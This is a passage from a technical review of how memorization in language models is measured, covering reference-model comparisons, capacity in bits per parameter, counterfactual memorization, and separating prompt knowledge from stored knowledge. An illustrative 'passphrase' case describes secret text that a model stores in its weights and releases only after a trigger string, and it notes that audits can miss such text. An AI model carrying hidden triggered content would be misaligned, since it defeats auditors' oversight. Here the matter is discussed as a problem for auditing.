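The program can use R in the first term and both models in the second. The difference is the number of bits that M saves someone who already has R. One of the paper's examples is a question asking for 2^100, which has 31 digits. A reference model that can multiply produces these digits without M's help, so M's unintended memorization of them is close to zero, even though they look like about 100 bits of information.

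Morris and colleagues estimate K from the models' probabilities. They use the surprisal under R for K(x | R), and the lower of the two models' surprisals for K(x | R, M), because a program with access to both models can use whichever predicts the text better. If the surprisal is 300 bits under R and 40 bits under M, the estimated difference is 260 bits. The estimate can never be negative, so if the surprisal under M is 320 bits, the estimate is zero.

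That rule biases the average over many texts upward. Suppose two models are equally good and neither has seen the texts. Each will do slightly better on about half of them by chance. The estimate counts M's advantage on the texts where it does better and records zero for the rest, so the average is above zero even though M memorized nothing.

### How much a model can hold

To measure a model's total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens. Random data has no patterns to generalize from, so every bit a model saves in encoding it comes from memorization. The experiment doesn't need a reference model, because the surprisal of random data is known exactly. For example, 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 take 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

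As the random dataset grew, the number of bits that a model stored rose and then leveled off at a value proportional to its number of weights. That value was 3.51 bits per weight for weights stored as 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision increased capacity by less than a tenth. The paper's summary figure is about 3.6 bits per weight.

Models trained on ordinary text also memorized until they reached capacity. With still more data, unintended memorization fell and the models generalized more. Models trained on large datasets with duplicates removed could still complete some training passages, but they completed unseen passages about as often, so general ability was enough to explain these successes.

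Other experiments arrive at lower capacities:

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 100 times | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, very small models | 0.785 |

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Because they drew the details at random, they could count the bits in each fact. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and an employer was one of 263, or about 8 bits. The city where a person worked added no bits because it followed from the employer. The biographies usually varied in wording, and the models had to answer questions about the facts, whereas a model that memorizes a random string only has to reproduce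 it in one fixed order. This difference may partly explain why the figure is lower than the one for random strings.

Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the models' capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Junk in the training data had a larger effect. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful texts, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, raised this to half.

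Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, repeated the random-data measurement on models with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 weights. Each model had to give one random label after four random tokens, and only the label counted. Training continually shrank the weights and switched off random parts of the network, two common techniques that discourage memorization. Song and Ye caution that 0.785 bits per parameter is what these models achieved in training, not the most they could hold. Bits per parameter therefore depends on the training procedure and the kind of data as well as the size of the model.

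### Guessing a model's size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reverses the argument and estimates the size of models whose size is undisclosed from what they know. The test has 1,400 questions, from easy to very obscure, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. A model can't work out that year by reasoning, so it must either have stored it or guess. With about 500 plausible years, the answer carries about 9 bits of information.

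Li removed 89 ambiguous questions and plotted the scores of 93 open models against their known sizes. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The capacity figures contribute very little to this estimate. At 9 bits each, the answers to all the remaining questions total about 12,000 bits, which 6,000 weights could hold at 2 bits per weight. The estimate depends on the curve fitted to the open models, so it assumes that a secret model that stores these facts also stores a vast number of equally obscure ones. The curve is least certain for the largest models because few open models have more than a trillion weights.

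The estimates also depend on how answers are scored. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), by Sturb and LawrenceC, reports that Li's code did not score the questions as Li's paper described, and that the estimates changed a lot with the penalty for wrong answers. Li then dropped the penalty but still counts refusals as ignorance. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 892 billion weights in version 4.5 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later models declining to answer more often.

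### What a capacity limit implies for one output

A large model doesn't have the capacity to contain all its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens can hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. If ordinary prose takes 3 bits per token, the training text comes to 45 trillion bits, about 1,500 times the model's capacity.

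The model could still hold a given book. A novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 300,000 bits at the same rate, so the model has room for some 96,000 such novels if it stores nothing else. Models also divide their capacity unevenly. Some texts appear thousands of times in the training data, and the experiment with marked biographies suggests that a model can favor one kind of source over another. With an average of 0.002 bits per token, a model can store the Gettysburg Address in full and nothing specific about most web pages.

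So neither a defendant citing the small average nor a plaintiff citing the large total can show whether a model holds a copy of a certain article without measuring that article.

### Dividing one text's bits into three parts

We can combine the prompt value with the comparison between models to account for all the bits of a single target. The following identity is our own, although it only adds and subtracts the same quantities. Write S_R for surprisal under the reference model and S_M for surprisal under the tested model. Then

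S_R(target) = [S_R(target) − S_R(target | prompt)] + [S_R(target | prompt) − S_M(target | prompt)] + S_M(target | prompt).

The total is the number of bits the reference model needs without a prompt. The first bracket is the prompt's share, the bits that the prompt saves the reference model. The second is the weights' share, the further bits that the tested model saves when given the same prompt. The remainder is the number of bits the tested model still needs.

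The figures in this table are illustrative. The entry for the famous speech covers only about its first hundred tokens, because the whole speech would take more than 1,000 bits.

| Target | Prompt's share | Weights' share | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The famous speech | 20 | 275 | 5 | 300 |
| The copied text | 298 | 0 | 2 | 300 |
| The passphrase | 0 | 295 | 5 | 300 |
| The count | 28 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
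| The stock phrase | 22 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| maria.keller@tolvera.com | 47 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| sunbird7@tolvera.com | 20 | 37 | 3 | 60 |

The copied text and the passphrase had nearly the same prompt value, but they get opposite results here because only the copied passage helps the reference model predict the output. The request for the Gettysburg Address reduces the bits the reference model needs by about 20, because the title suggests a solemn speech about a battle, but the exact words have to come from the tested model's weights.

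The prompt's share measures what the prompt and the reference model's general ability achieve together, so a large share doesn't mean that the prompt contained the words of the output. For example, the opening of the stock phrase is worth 22 bits to the reference model only because that model has also learned English.

The method can miss memorization. If the model memorized maria.keller@tolvera.com from a web page, the row for Maria Keller's address stays the same, because the reference model can guess the address anyway and memorization adds almost no bits. A short fact also can't produce a large weights' share. The weights can supply at most about 9 bits for a museum's founding year, however firmly the model has stored it.

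Measuring the weights' share has a precedent in copyright research. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it is under a "safe" model, whose training data excludes the copyrighted work. In the terms used here, k caps the weights' share. The bound can still hold when a user pastes a passage into the prompt, because both models will print it. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting the passage into a word processor.

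Even if the weights' share of each output is small, the total over many outputs can be large. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, constructs a model that answers each prompt with something close to a fair coin flip, so the weights' share of each answer is tiny. A user who sends enough prompts can still reconstruct the entire training set word for word. To measure what a whole conversation revealed, an auditor therefore has to add up the weights' shares of all the outputs. When someone extracts a book piece by piece and feeds each piece back in, the weights' shares of the pieces add up exactly to their share of the whole, but the prompt's shares don't because each new prompt contains text that the model has just supplied.

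### The order of the comparison

The identity adds the prompt first, then switches from the reference model to the tested model. We could equally switch models first and then add the prompt. For the speech, suppose the tested model needs 40 bits without a prompt. The weights then save 260 bits and the prompt saves 35, which is similar to the earlier result.

For the passphrase, the result is reversed. Without the string, the tested model predicts the secret text no better than the reference model, so the weights save nothing and the prompt saves 295 bits. Neither the string nor the stored text helps alone, so the whole saving goes to whichever is introduced second. Introducing the prompt first is better for an audit because it measures how much the prompt would help a model that had never been trained on the target.

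The same case shows why a weights' share of zero does not rule out secret text stored in a model's weights. If an auditor tries the wrong string, the two models will be equally bad at predicting the secret text, so the result applies only to the prompt the auditor used.

### Choosing the reference model

The division also depends heavily on the reference model. Here is the same illustrative passage of the Gettysburg Address with four different references:

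| Reference | Prompt's share | Weights' share | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens | 0 | 1,556 | 5 | 1,561 |
| A small model that lacks the speech | 10 | 365 | 5 | 380 |
| A similar model that lacks the speech | 20 | 275 | 5 | 300 |
| The tested model itself | 35 | 0 | 5 | 40 |

Song and Ye's measurement uses a uniform guess as its reference, which suits random labels. For English prose, this reference would count everything the model has learned about grammar and spelling toward the weights' share. If the reference is the model itself, the weights' share is always zero, and the calculation reduces to the prompt value.

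A reference model that has memorized the target gives almost the same result as the last row. This is a practical problem for the Gettysburg Address, because nearly any large collection of web text contains it. A model trained before a text was published can't have memorized it, but such a model is usually older and weaker, and it lacks information about recent events that the text may mention.

If the reference model is weak, a more capable model looks as if it had memorized the text. The figures from *Progressive Cramming* imply that Llama 3.1 8B needs about 0.7 fewer bits per token than Pythia 1.4B on old books. Measured against Pythia, Llama's weights would therefore supply about 70 bits over a hundred tokens, but much of that could be general skill. How much skill matters depends on the target. Li found that newer open models knew hardly any more obscure facts than older ones of the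 same size, although their reasoning scores had risen quickly. A somewhat outdated reference may therefore be good enough for a founding year but not for a mathematical argument.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model, which has had further training on a narrower set of texts, with the same model from just before the fine-tuning. The difference measures what the fine-tuning changed. If the model had already memorized a text in its earlier training, the comparison will correctly show that fine-tuning added little, even though the weights hold the text.

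However, fine-tuning adds more than memorization. *TRAP* (2026) points out that a model that has learned its new task well appears to be memorizing, even on passages it has never seen. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters. The model learns the layout, the abbreviations and the usual order of the findings, so it predicts a new letter much better than the original model does. A fairer reference than the original model would be one fine-tuned on similar letters from other patients.

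### Negative shares

The shares can also be negative. A misleading prompt raises the reference model's surprisal, which makes the prompt's share negative. The weights' share is negative when the tested model predicts the target worse than the reference model does, as can happen with a chat model trained not to recite long texts. Suppose such a model gives the passage from the speech a surprisal of 380 bits after the request, while the reference model gives it 280. The weights' share is then −100 bits, and the full division is 20 − 100 + 380 = 300. The negative share is correct for this output because the weights made the speech less likely, but the speech may still be stored in them.

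Taking the lower of the two surprisals, as Morris and colleagues do, would change the division to 20 + 0 + 280. The parts would still add up, but the 280 bits would be what someone with both models needs to encode the output, and would no longer describe the tested model alone. For an account of one output, keeping the negative value is better.

An auditor can allow for a general difference in ability between the models by measuring the weights' share on similar texts that neither model was trained on. If the tested model saves 60 to 80 bits on those and 275 on the target, general ability is a poor explanation for the 275. A formal test based on reference models has a stricter requirement. According to Cooper and colleagues, if the tested model has not trained on the text, it must be statistically interchangeable with reference models that haven't either. A reference model from another developer,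 with a different size and different training data, does not meet this condition. For example, it may have trained on far fewer of Lincoln's other speeches, and would then do worse on this one even if neither model had trained on it.

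## Retraining without the text: counterfactual memorization

The ideal reference model would differ from the tested model only in that its training data would not include the target. Researchers have to repeat the whole training to get such a model. They then give both models the same prompt. Since the prompt, the model design and the rest of the data are the same, any systematic difference between their outputs must come from how training on the target changed the weights.

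Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text as

average score of models trained with the text − average score of models trained without it.

Their score is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable next token, given the true earlier tokens, is correct. If models trained with a text get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 40%, the text's counterfactual memorization is 0.5. Other studies use surprisal as the score. The difference is then the weights' share of the bits, measured against the best possible reference model and averaged over many training runs.

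The averaging is necessary because two training runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. The runs start from different random weights and see the texts in a different order. One text among millions usually has a smaller effect than these random differences, so comparing a single pair of models would show mostly noise.

### Four hundred models per dataset

Training a separate set of models for every text would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues used the same models for all texts. They took about two million documents from each of three collections: news, general web pages and English Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. Rankings of the documents by counterfactual memorization were nearly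 the same when computed from separate groups of 96 models, so 400 was probably more than enough.

These are some of the scores for the news collection:

| Document | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|
| A report on job discrimination, printed entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
| A recipe for pork and noodle soup | 0.58 |
| A news story about a suspended student in Texas | 0.28 |
| An automated notice about stock options | 0.04 |

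The highest scores went to unusual text, such as tables, lists, and passages in capitals or in several languages. Reports of particular events came next. The options notice scored low because the collection contained many nearly identical notices about other companies. Some very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

The absolute scores are probably much higher than they would be for a large commercial model, because Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes over the data and large models usually get about one. Accuracy on new documents began to fall after about five passes. In later fine-tuning experiments, *TRAP* found that memorization kept rising until roughly ten times the training length that was best for unseen text.

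The same 400 models can show how training on one document affects the prediction of another. The calculation is the same, except that the models are scored on the second document. For example, training on one news report about a book by Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on a nearly identical report from another website by 12 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also applied this method to articles written by Grover, a news-writing model with 1.5 billion weights, and found weaker influences. The method comes close to identifying the source of an output, but it measures the document's effect on the 400 small models, not on Grover.

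### What the comparison gives for the test cases

Models trained with and without the copied passage can both repeat it, so its score is zero. The count and the stock phrase also score close to zero, because no single document taught the models to count or to apologize. The passphrase scores very high if the prompt includes the string and the retrained models were trained on none of the examples that taught the reply.

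If one web page gave Maria Keller's address as sunbird7@tolvera.com, removing that page would make the address much harder to predict, and the score would be high. Removing a page with maria.keller@tolvera.com would change little, since models trained without it could still predict the address from her name.

The famous speech scores close to zero if researchers remove only one of its many copies, even though nearly all of its wording comes from the weights.

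### The best score reachable without the text

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter comparison called contextual memorization. They observe that a model's surprisal at an unseen text first falls during training, as the model learns the language, and later rises, as it fits the peculiarities of its training texts. Counterfactual memorization, as they define it, compares the models trained with and without the text after the same amount of training. By then, the surprisal of the model trained without the text may have risen from its lowest point, which makes the other model seem to have memorized more.

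Contextual memorization uses the lowest surprisal that the model without the text reached at any point:

contextual memorization = (lowest surprisal without the text − surprisal with the text) ÷ lowest surprisal without the text

If the result is negative, the score is zero. The figures in this example are illustrative:

| Passes over the data | Surprisal without the text | Surprisal with the text | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
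|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 bits | 70 bits | 7% | 0% |
| 5 | 60 bits | 50 bits | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 90 bits | 30 bits | 67% | 50% |

After three passes, the model trained with the text is ahead, but the surprisal of the model trained without it will soon fall below 70 bits just from learning the language. After 20 passes, the models differ by 60 bits, 30 of them only because the model trained without the text got worse. The contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual one, because a model's lowest surprisal can't exceed its surprisal at any given moment.

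The choice between the two scores depends on the purpose. An attacker who wants to know whether a text was in the training data can exploit any gap between the models, including the early gap. The contextual score is better for deciding whether an output required memory of the text, because it excludes anything a well-trained model could have produced without training on the text.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures on artificial languages whose grammars they controlled. They trained Mistral 7B on strings that occurred with different frequencies. The most frequent string was the first to count as memorized under a fixed surprisal threshold, but the last under the counterfactual and contextual measures. A frequent string follows rules that many other strings share, so a model can predict it well without having seen it. Not every language they tried gave exactly this order.

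Ghosh and colleagues apply the idea less convincingly to ordinary text. They took 10,000 strings that Pythia 1B had reportedly memorized and tested them on OLMo 1B, which has different training data. OLMo got at least 90% of the tokens right for 52% of the strings, and they conclude that such strings are predictable from context. But OLMo perfectly completed two of their examples that suggest otherwise, a passage from the Acts of the Apostles and a security checksum from the code of a web page. A checksum is in effect a random string, so no model could predict it from context, and both models must have learned it from pages that use the same script.

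### Text that models complete after its removal

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that retrained models still completed about 40% of the passages removed from their training data. The researchers first trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave a model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 passages. Deleting every exact copy of these passages before retraining removed only 0.05% of the data.

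The researchers randomly chose a few of the passages that the retrained model could still complete, searched the original data for similar text, and found near-copies of every one. One passage, from a genealogy site, contained questions about the Irish McSweeney family's origin and coat of arms. The site has the same questions about other surnames, so a model can learn the wording from those pages and take the name from the prompt.

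Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a model of about 1.5 billion weights trained on 210 billion tokens. It completed 74.4% of the test passages without having seen them verbatim. The model and data were different, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the effect clearly holds in more than one setup.

The first study also showed that a model can learn a text from damaged copies alone. The researchers took a post about tokenization that was too recent to be in the models' training data and made 2,000 copies with about half the tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion weights reproduced the original word for word after it was fine-tuned on these copies.

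These results make extraction weaker evidence that a passage was in the training data. A model may have learned the passage from near-copies, excerpts or damaged versions, so whether the passage itself counts as a member depends on how much overlap one requires.

The results also matter for unlearning, where researchers usually treat a model retrained without the unwanted text as the standard a method should match. Here the retrained model still reproduced two-fifths of the passages, so meeting that standard would not guarantee that a model stops producing a text.

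### Ten documents that state one fact

The surviving passages illustrate the main limit of counterfactual memorization, which is that removing any one document makes almost no difference when many others carry the same information.

Suppose ten web pages state that a small museum opened in 1887, and nothing else in the training data gives the year. As with the museum question earlier, the year has a surprisal of about 9 bits for a model that has read none of them. The other figures are illustrative:

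| Pages in the training data | Surprisal of "1887" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 bits |
| 9 | 1.1 bits |
| 5 | 1.8 bits |
| 2 | 4.0 bits |
| 1 | 6.0 bits |
| 0 | 9.0 bits |

Removing one page raises the surprisal by 0.1 bits, so each page has a counterfactual memorization of 0.1 bits, and the ten scores add up to 1 bit. But removing all ten pages raises the surprisal by 8 bits, which is how much the weights hold about the year. The individual scores miss seven-eighths of this because each page is measured with the other nine still in the training data.

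Zhang and colleagues trained models on random quarters of the data, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. A model trained without one of the ten pages is still trained on at least one of the other nine about 92% of the time (1 − 0.75^9). With a hundred pages, it would almost always be trained on several. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that the score fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. They consider this an advantage because they wanted a measure that picks out rare details and excludes common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France.

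Counterfactual memorization has a serious drawback as a way to find out whether content came from the weights or the prompt. A fact stated on a thousand pages is more likely to be in the weights than a fact stated on one, yet each of the thousand pages scores close to zero. A low score shows that the model didn't need that document. To show that the weights hold the fact, researchers have to remove every document that conveys it, which for a broad subject means removing the whole topic.

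Finding all those documents is difficult. One page may give the museum's year in another language, and another may mention only its centenary in 1987. A search for "1887" would miss the second page, but a model could still learn the year from it. If researchers overlook even one page in the example, the measured difference falls from 8 bits to 5.

Removing too much causes the opposite error. The deletion study's stricter filter brought completions down to about 1%, but it removed all text that shared any five consecutive tokens with the passages, which was 31% of the training data. A model trained on so much less text may fail for reasons unrelated to the passages. Models trained on data filtered by topic have the same problem. A fairer comparison would need another model trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed.

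### Cheaper substitutes

Retraining takes a lot of compute even for small models. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,200 models for their three collections, and Tiwari and colleagues needed 50 retrained models just to check their prior-aware ratio. For the largest current models, a single retraining would take about as much compute as the original training.

One way to avoid retraining is to use the copies of a model that its developers saved during training. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, did this with the Pythia models, for which both the saved copies and the order of the training data are public. They adapted a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

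memorization of a batch = improvement on the batch since just before the model trained on it − improvement on unseen texts over the same period

Suppose the average surprisal of a batch of training texts falls from 6,000 to 5,880 bits, while that of unseen texts falls from 6,050 to 5,960. Surprisal fell by 120 bits on the batch and by 90 on the unseen texts, so training on the batch accounts for the other 30 bits. The method assumes that without this training, surprisal would have fallen as much on the batch as on the unseen texts. This is reasonable if the order of the data is random.

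Lesci and colleagues followed 16,300 sequences through 96 saved copies of each model. Larger models memorized more and kept it longer, while the smallest, with 70 million weights, showed no lasting memorization. By the end of the first pass over the data, many batches had effects too small to distinguish from zero, and the last batches had the largest effects. Memorization patterns in a model with 410 million weights predicted those in the 12-billion-weight model, so developers could test the order of their data on a small model first.

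This method estimates memorization in one actual model, which is an advantage over retraining. Averaging over hundreds of runs shows what models with a certain design and training procedure tend to memorize, which may differ from what the model in question has memorized. But the method gives only averages for groups of texts, and a group with an average near zero can include a few texts that the model has memorized word for word. Redundant documents are also a problem. If the model learned a fact from an earlier batch, it already predicts a later page containing that fact well, so the estimate for that page will be low.

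The method in *TRAP* needs only two models. It splits the data at random into halves, trains one model on each, and uses each model as the reference for the other's texts. Averaged over all texts and possible splits, the difference between a model and its reference equals the ordinary gap between performance on training data and on new data. For a single text, it also includes chance differences between the two training runs. Facts repeated across documents cancel out almost completely because both models usually see them. If ten pages state a fact, the chance that all ten end up in the same half is 1 in 512.

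In one *TRAP* experiment, researchers trained models to read a fictional job applicant's file and give a "portal number", which was calculated from six details in the file by an unstated rule. To test for memorization, they then gave the models only the applicant's name and identification number. The models memorized almost nothing when the rule was easy to learn, but when it was too hard, they stored the portal numbers with the names instead. Whether a model memorizes an answer therefore depends partly on whether it can learn to calculate it.

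Bordt and Pawelczyk saved money by running ten experiments in one training run. They changed 1.8% of the training data, divided among the experiments, and compared the result with the existing OLMo 2 model, which was trained without the changes. They tested whether the experiments interfered with each other and found very little interference. Some of the added texts described invented people and places that nobody else had written about, which avoids the problem of redundant documents. The approach works only for texts that researchers choose before training, so it can't show what a finished model learned from a particular novel.

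Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, vary the pressure to memorize instead of the data. They train a model on a mixture of two objectives:

training loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss exaggerates the differences between the model's predictions, so training pushes it harder toward near-certainty about the texts it sees. Raising α from 0 to 1 produces models with the same design and data but increasing pressure to memorize. The researchers added 50 questions and answers from each of five multiple-choice tests to the training data and held out another 950 from each. In all 30 combinations of six models and five tests, accuracy on the added questions rose with α. Accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed.

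Such a family could help check other measures, since a good measure of memorization should rise with α for the added questions and stay flat for the rest. It can't replace retraining without the text, because every model in the family has trained on the same data, and even at α = 0 a model memorizes as much as it would in ordinary training. Repeated answers to the same prompt also became more alike at higher values of α, so a change in a model's output could come from greater certainty in general rather than from more memorization.

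## When an answer could come from context or from memory

A fact can be worded in many ways, so a test that looks for one particular string would miss many correct answers. An explanation of several sentences is even harder to match. Researchers who study facts therefore usually compare answers instead of exact wording, and ask whether an answer came from a document in the prompt or from the weights.

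### Making the prompt contradict the weights

Most of this research uses a conflict test. A researcher asks the model a question with no document, then asks it again with a statement in the prompt that contradicts the first answer. If the model now repeats the statement, the answer came from the prompt. If it keeps its first answer, that answer presumably came from the weights.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, many about films and books. In one question, the prompt falsely names David Nutter as the director of an obscure film that Gus Trikonis directed. The table shows how often the models adopted the prompt's false statement. The last column covers 100 questions.

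| Model | Statement, then question | After the model had already answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false statement almost every time. Each model's weights were the same under every instruction, so GPT-5.5's figures of 98% and 6% don't measure how much information its weights hold.

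In the middle column, the prompt already included the model's own answer. Jeripity Venkata takes the lower rates there as a sign that stored knowledge competes better once something has activated it, but the model may just have been staying consistent with its earlier answer. The difference between obscure and well-known subjects is better evidence that the weights mattered. Claude's own answer was in the prompt for both groups, yet it followed the false statement for 95% of the questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 72% of those about the most-viewed.

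Jeripity Venkata contrasts two earlier conflict tests that gave very different results. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues swapped the key name in existing passages, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used newly written, fluent passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time. The gap may exist because a swapped name can clash with the rest of its passage, but the two studies also used different models.

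### Finding the unaided answer

A conflict test also depends on knowing what the model would have answered without the document. The models Jeripity Venkata tested got 40 to 62% of the questions right without one, and the test kept the questions they got wrong. This affects the result, because when a version of the test reminded Llama of its earlier answer, Llama followed the false statement on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

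*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) points out that the stored "memory answer" in one widely used question set is the answer GPT-4 gave when researchers built the set. A newer model may answer differently, so the statement in the prompt might not contradict that model's memory. *FutureBench* (2026) avoids this problem by first asking each model every question without a document, then classing the fact as known or unknown for that model.

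Even then, one reply may not represent what the model has stored in its weights. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 replies to each question, spread over 20 paraphrases, and tests statistically whether the model favors one answer, several or none, and whether the correct answer is among the favorites. A model that divides its replies 45%, 45% and 10% among three answers has two competing favorites, so its reply would often change on a second try even with no document in the prompt. A model that divides them 60%, 20% and 20% is about equally uncertain overall but has one clear favorite.

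### Documents that don't contradict anything

A document can displace a stored answer without contradicting it. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that context suppressed the trained answer in over 60% of cases for scientific questions. That figure covers irrelevant, incomplete and contradictory contexts together, and models recalled stored facts better when the context was irrelevant than when it was incomplete or contradictory. Jeripity Venkata cites the result more broadly than the paper supports, saying that even irrelevant context had this effect in over 60% of cases across six models and three kinds of knowledge.

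Irrelevant context still had a large effect. On one set of facts that each model had answered correctly without added context, five of the six models chose the option "unknown" 48 to 81% of the time when the prompt contained unrelated information. OpenAI's o1 did so only 6% of the time. The instructions had asked the models to combine the information with their own knowledge. When new instructions made them write out what they knew first, every model chose "unknown" less than 5% of the time. An auditor who relied on the first result would therefore have badly underestimated what the models stored in their weights.

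Some questions require information from both the context and the model's memory. In one example, the prompt includes the statement that a fictional character called Z-man was born on Earth, and the question is what shape his birth planet is. On scientific questions of this kind, most models did worse with the extra information than without it. Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without the added information but failed with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the context, sometimes responding that it was insufficient.

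### When both sources give the same answer

A document usually agrees with what the model has learned, and when it does, a conflict test doesn't help. Cheng and colleagues left these cases out of their main results because it is hard to tell which source the model used.

The museum that opened in 1887 shows why. The figures are illustrative and give the surprisal of "1887" in bits:

| | No document | Document that states the year |
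|---|---|---|
| Model never trained on the year | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| Model trained on the year | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Together, the document and the training save 8.9 bits. Removing only the document reduces that saving by 0.9 bits, and removing only the training reduces it by 0.1 bits. Either source could have supplied the other 7.9 bits, so removing one at a time doesn't reveal them.

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a framework with names for these parts. Information that either source could supply is redundant, information from only one source is unique, and information that appears only when both are present is synergistic. Most of what the two sources provide about the museum's year is redundant, while the passphrase and its secret text are an example of synergy. These quantities are averages over many cases, so they don't identify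 the source of a single answer.

Tools that score the passages in a prompt by deleting them and measuring the effect on the answer have trouble when the model has also stored the same information in its weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models questions alongside three passages from that collection and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. They adapted four scoring methods to label each passage as stored or new. All four were right about half the time, no better than chance, and the best result was 52%.

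The test may be slightly unfair to the methods. Its labels record whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data, but *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) notes that a model can still read such a passage from the prompt. A method that correctly detected this would be marked wrong.

Asking the model where its answer came from is no safer. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model names Paris as the capital of France whether the document supports the answer or is irrelevant. It attributes the answer to the document in the first case and to its own knowledge in the second. But the model could produce the same reports by rereading the document afterward, without any record of how it found the answer.

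### Reading the source from inside the model

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize an answer's source from the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. They did this without using conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. They took Wikipedia passages and chose a name in each. If the model could produce the name from memory, they deleted it from the passage, so the answer had to come from the weights; otherwise they left it in, so the answer had to come from the prompt.

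The best classifiers scored about 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the passages scored about 0.66, so wording explains some, but not most, of the best classifiers' success. In a harder test, the correct answer appeared in an unrelated passage, and a classifier that had done well elsewhere got only 72% right. When either the prompt or the model's memory could have supplied the answer, that classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt.

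Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, separately measure how much the weights and the prompt contribute to each token of an explanation. They give a model the same question and document with three instructions: use only the document, use only your own knowledge, or consider both. They copy hidden states from one run into another, layer by layer, to find the layers where this changes the answer. In those layers they learn two perpendicular directions. Replacing the hidden state's component along one direction should make the model give the answer stored in its weights, and replacing the component along the other should make it give the document's answer.

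For each token, let p be the size of the component along the stored-knowledge direction and c the size along the document direction. Then

stored share = p ÷ (p + c) and document share = c ÷ (p + c).

Earlier work used a single direction, with the document at one end and stored knowledge at the other. On that scale, an answer that draws strongly on both sources can look the same as one that draws on neither. Using two directions separates these cases, because p and c can both be large or both be small.

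In most explanations, the document's share was higher at the start. After that, the two shares were close, with stored knowledge slightly ahead. Both shares fluctuated more in long explanations. For the final answer, the model relied more on the document when the two sources conflicted and more on stored knowledge when they agreed. The finding about agreement comes largely from comparing whole datasets, and the datasets with more agreement also contained more commonsense questions.

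When the prompt and the model's memory agree, Brink and colleagues' classifier attributes most answers to the prompt, the opposite of what the other study found. Both studies used versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but with different questions. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has an independent record of which source the model used in these cases.

### Evidence that the internal measures are causal

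A pattern in the hidden states can accompany the use of context or memory without affecting the answer. To show that it does affect the answer, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the answer changes.

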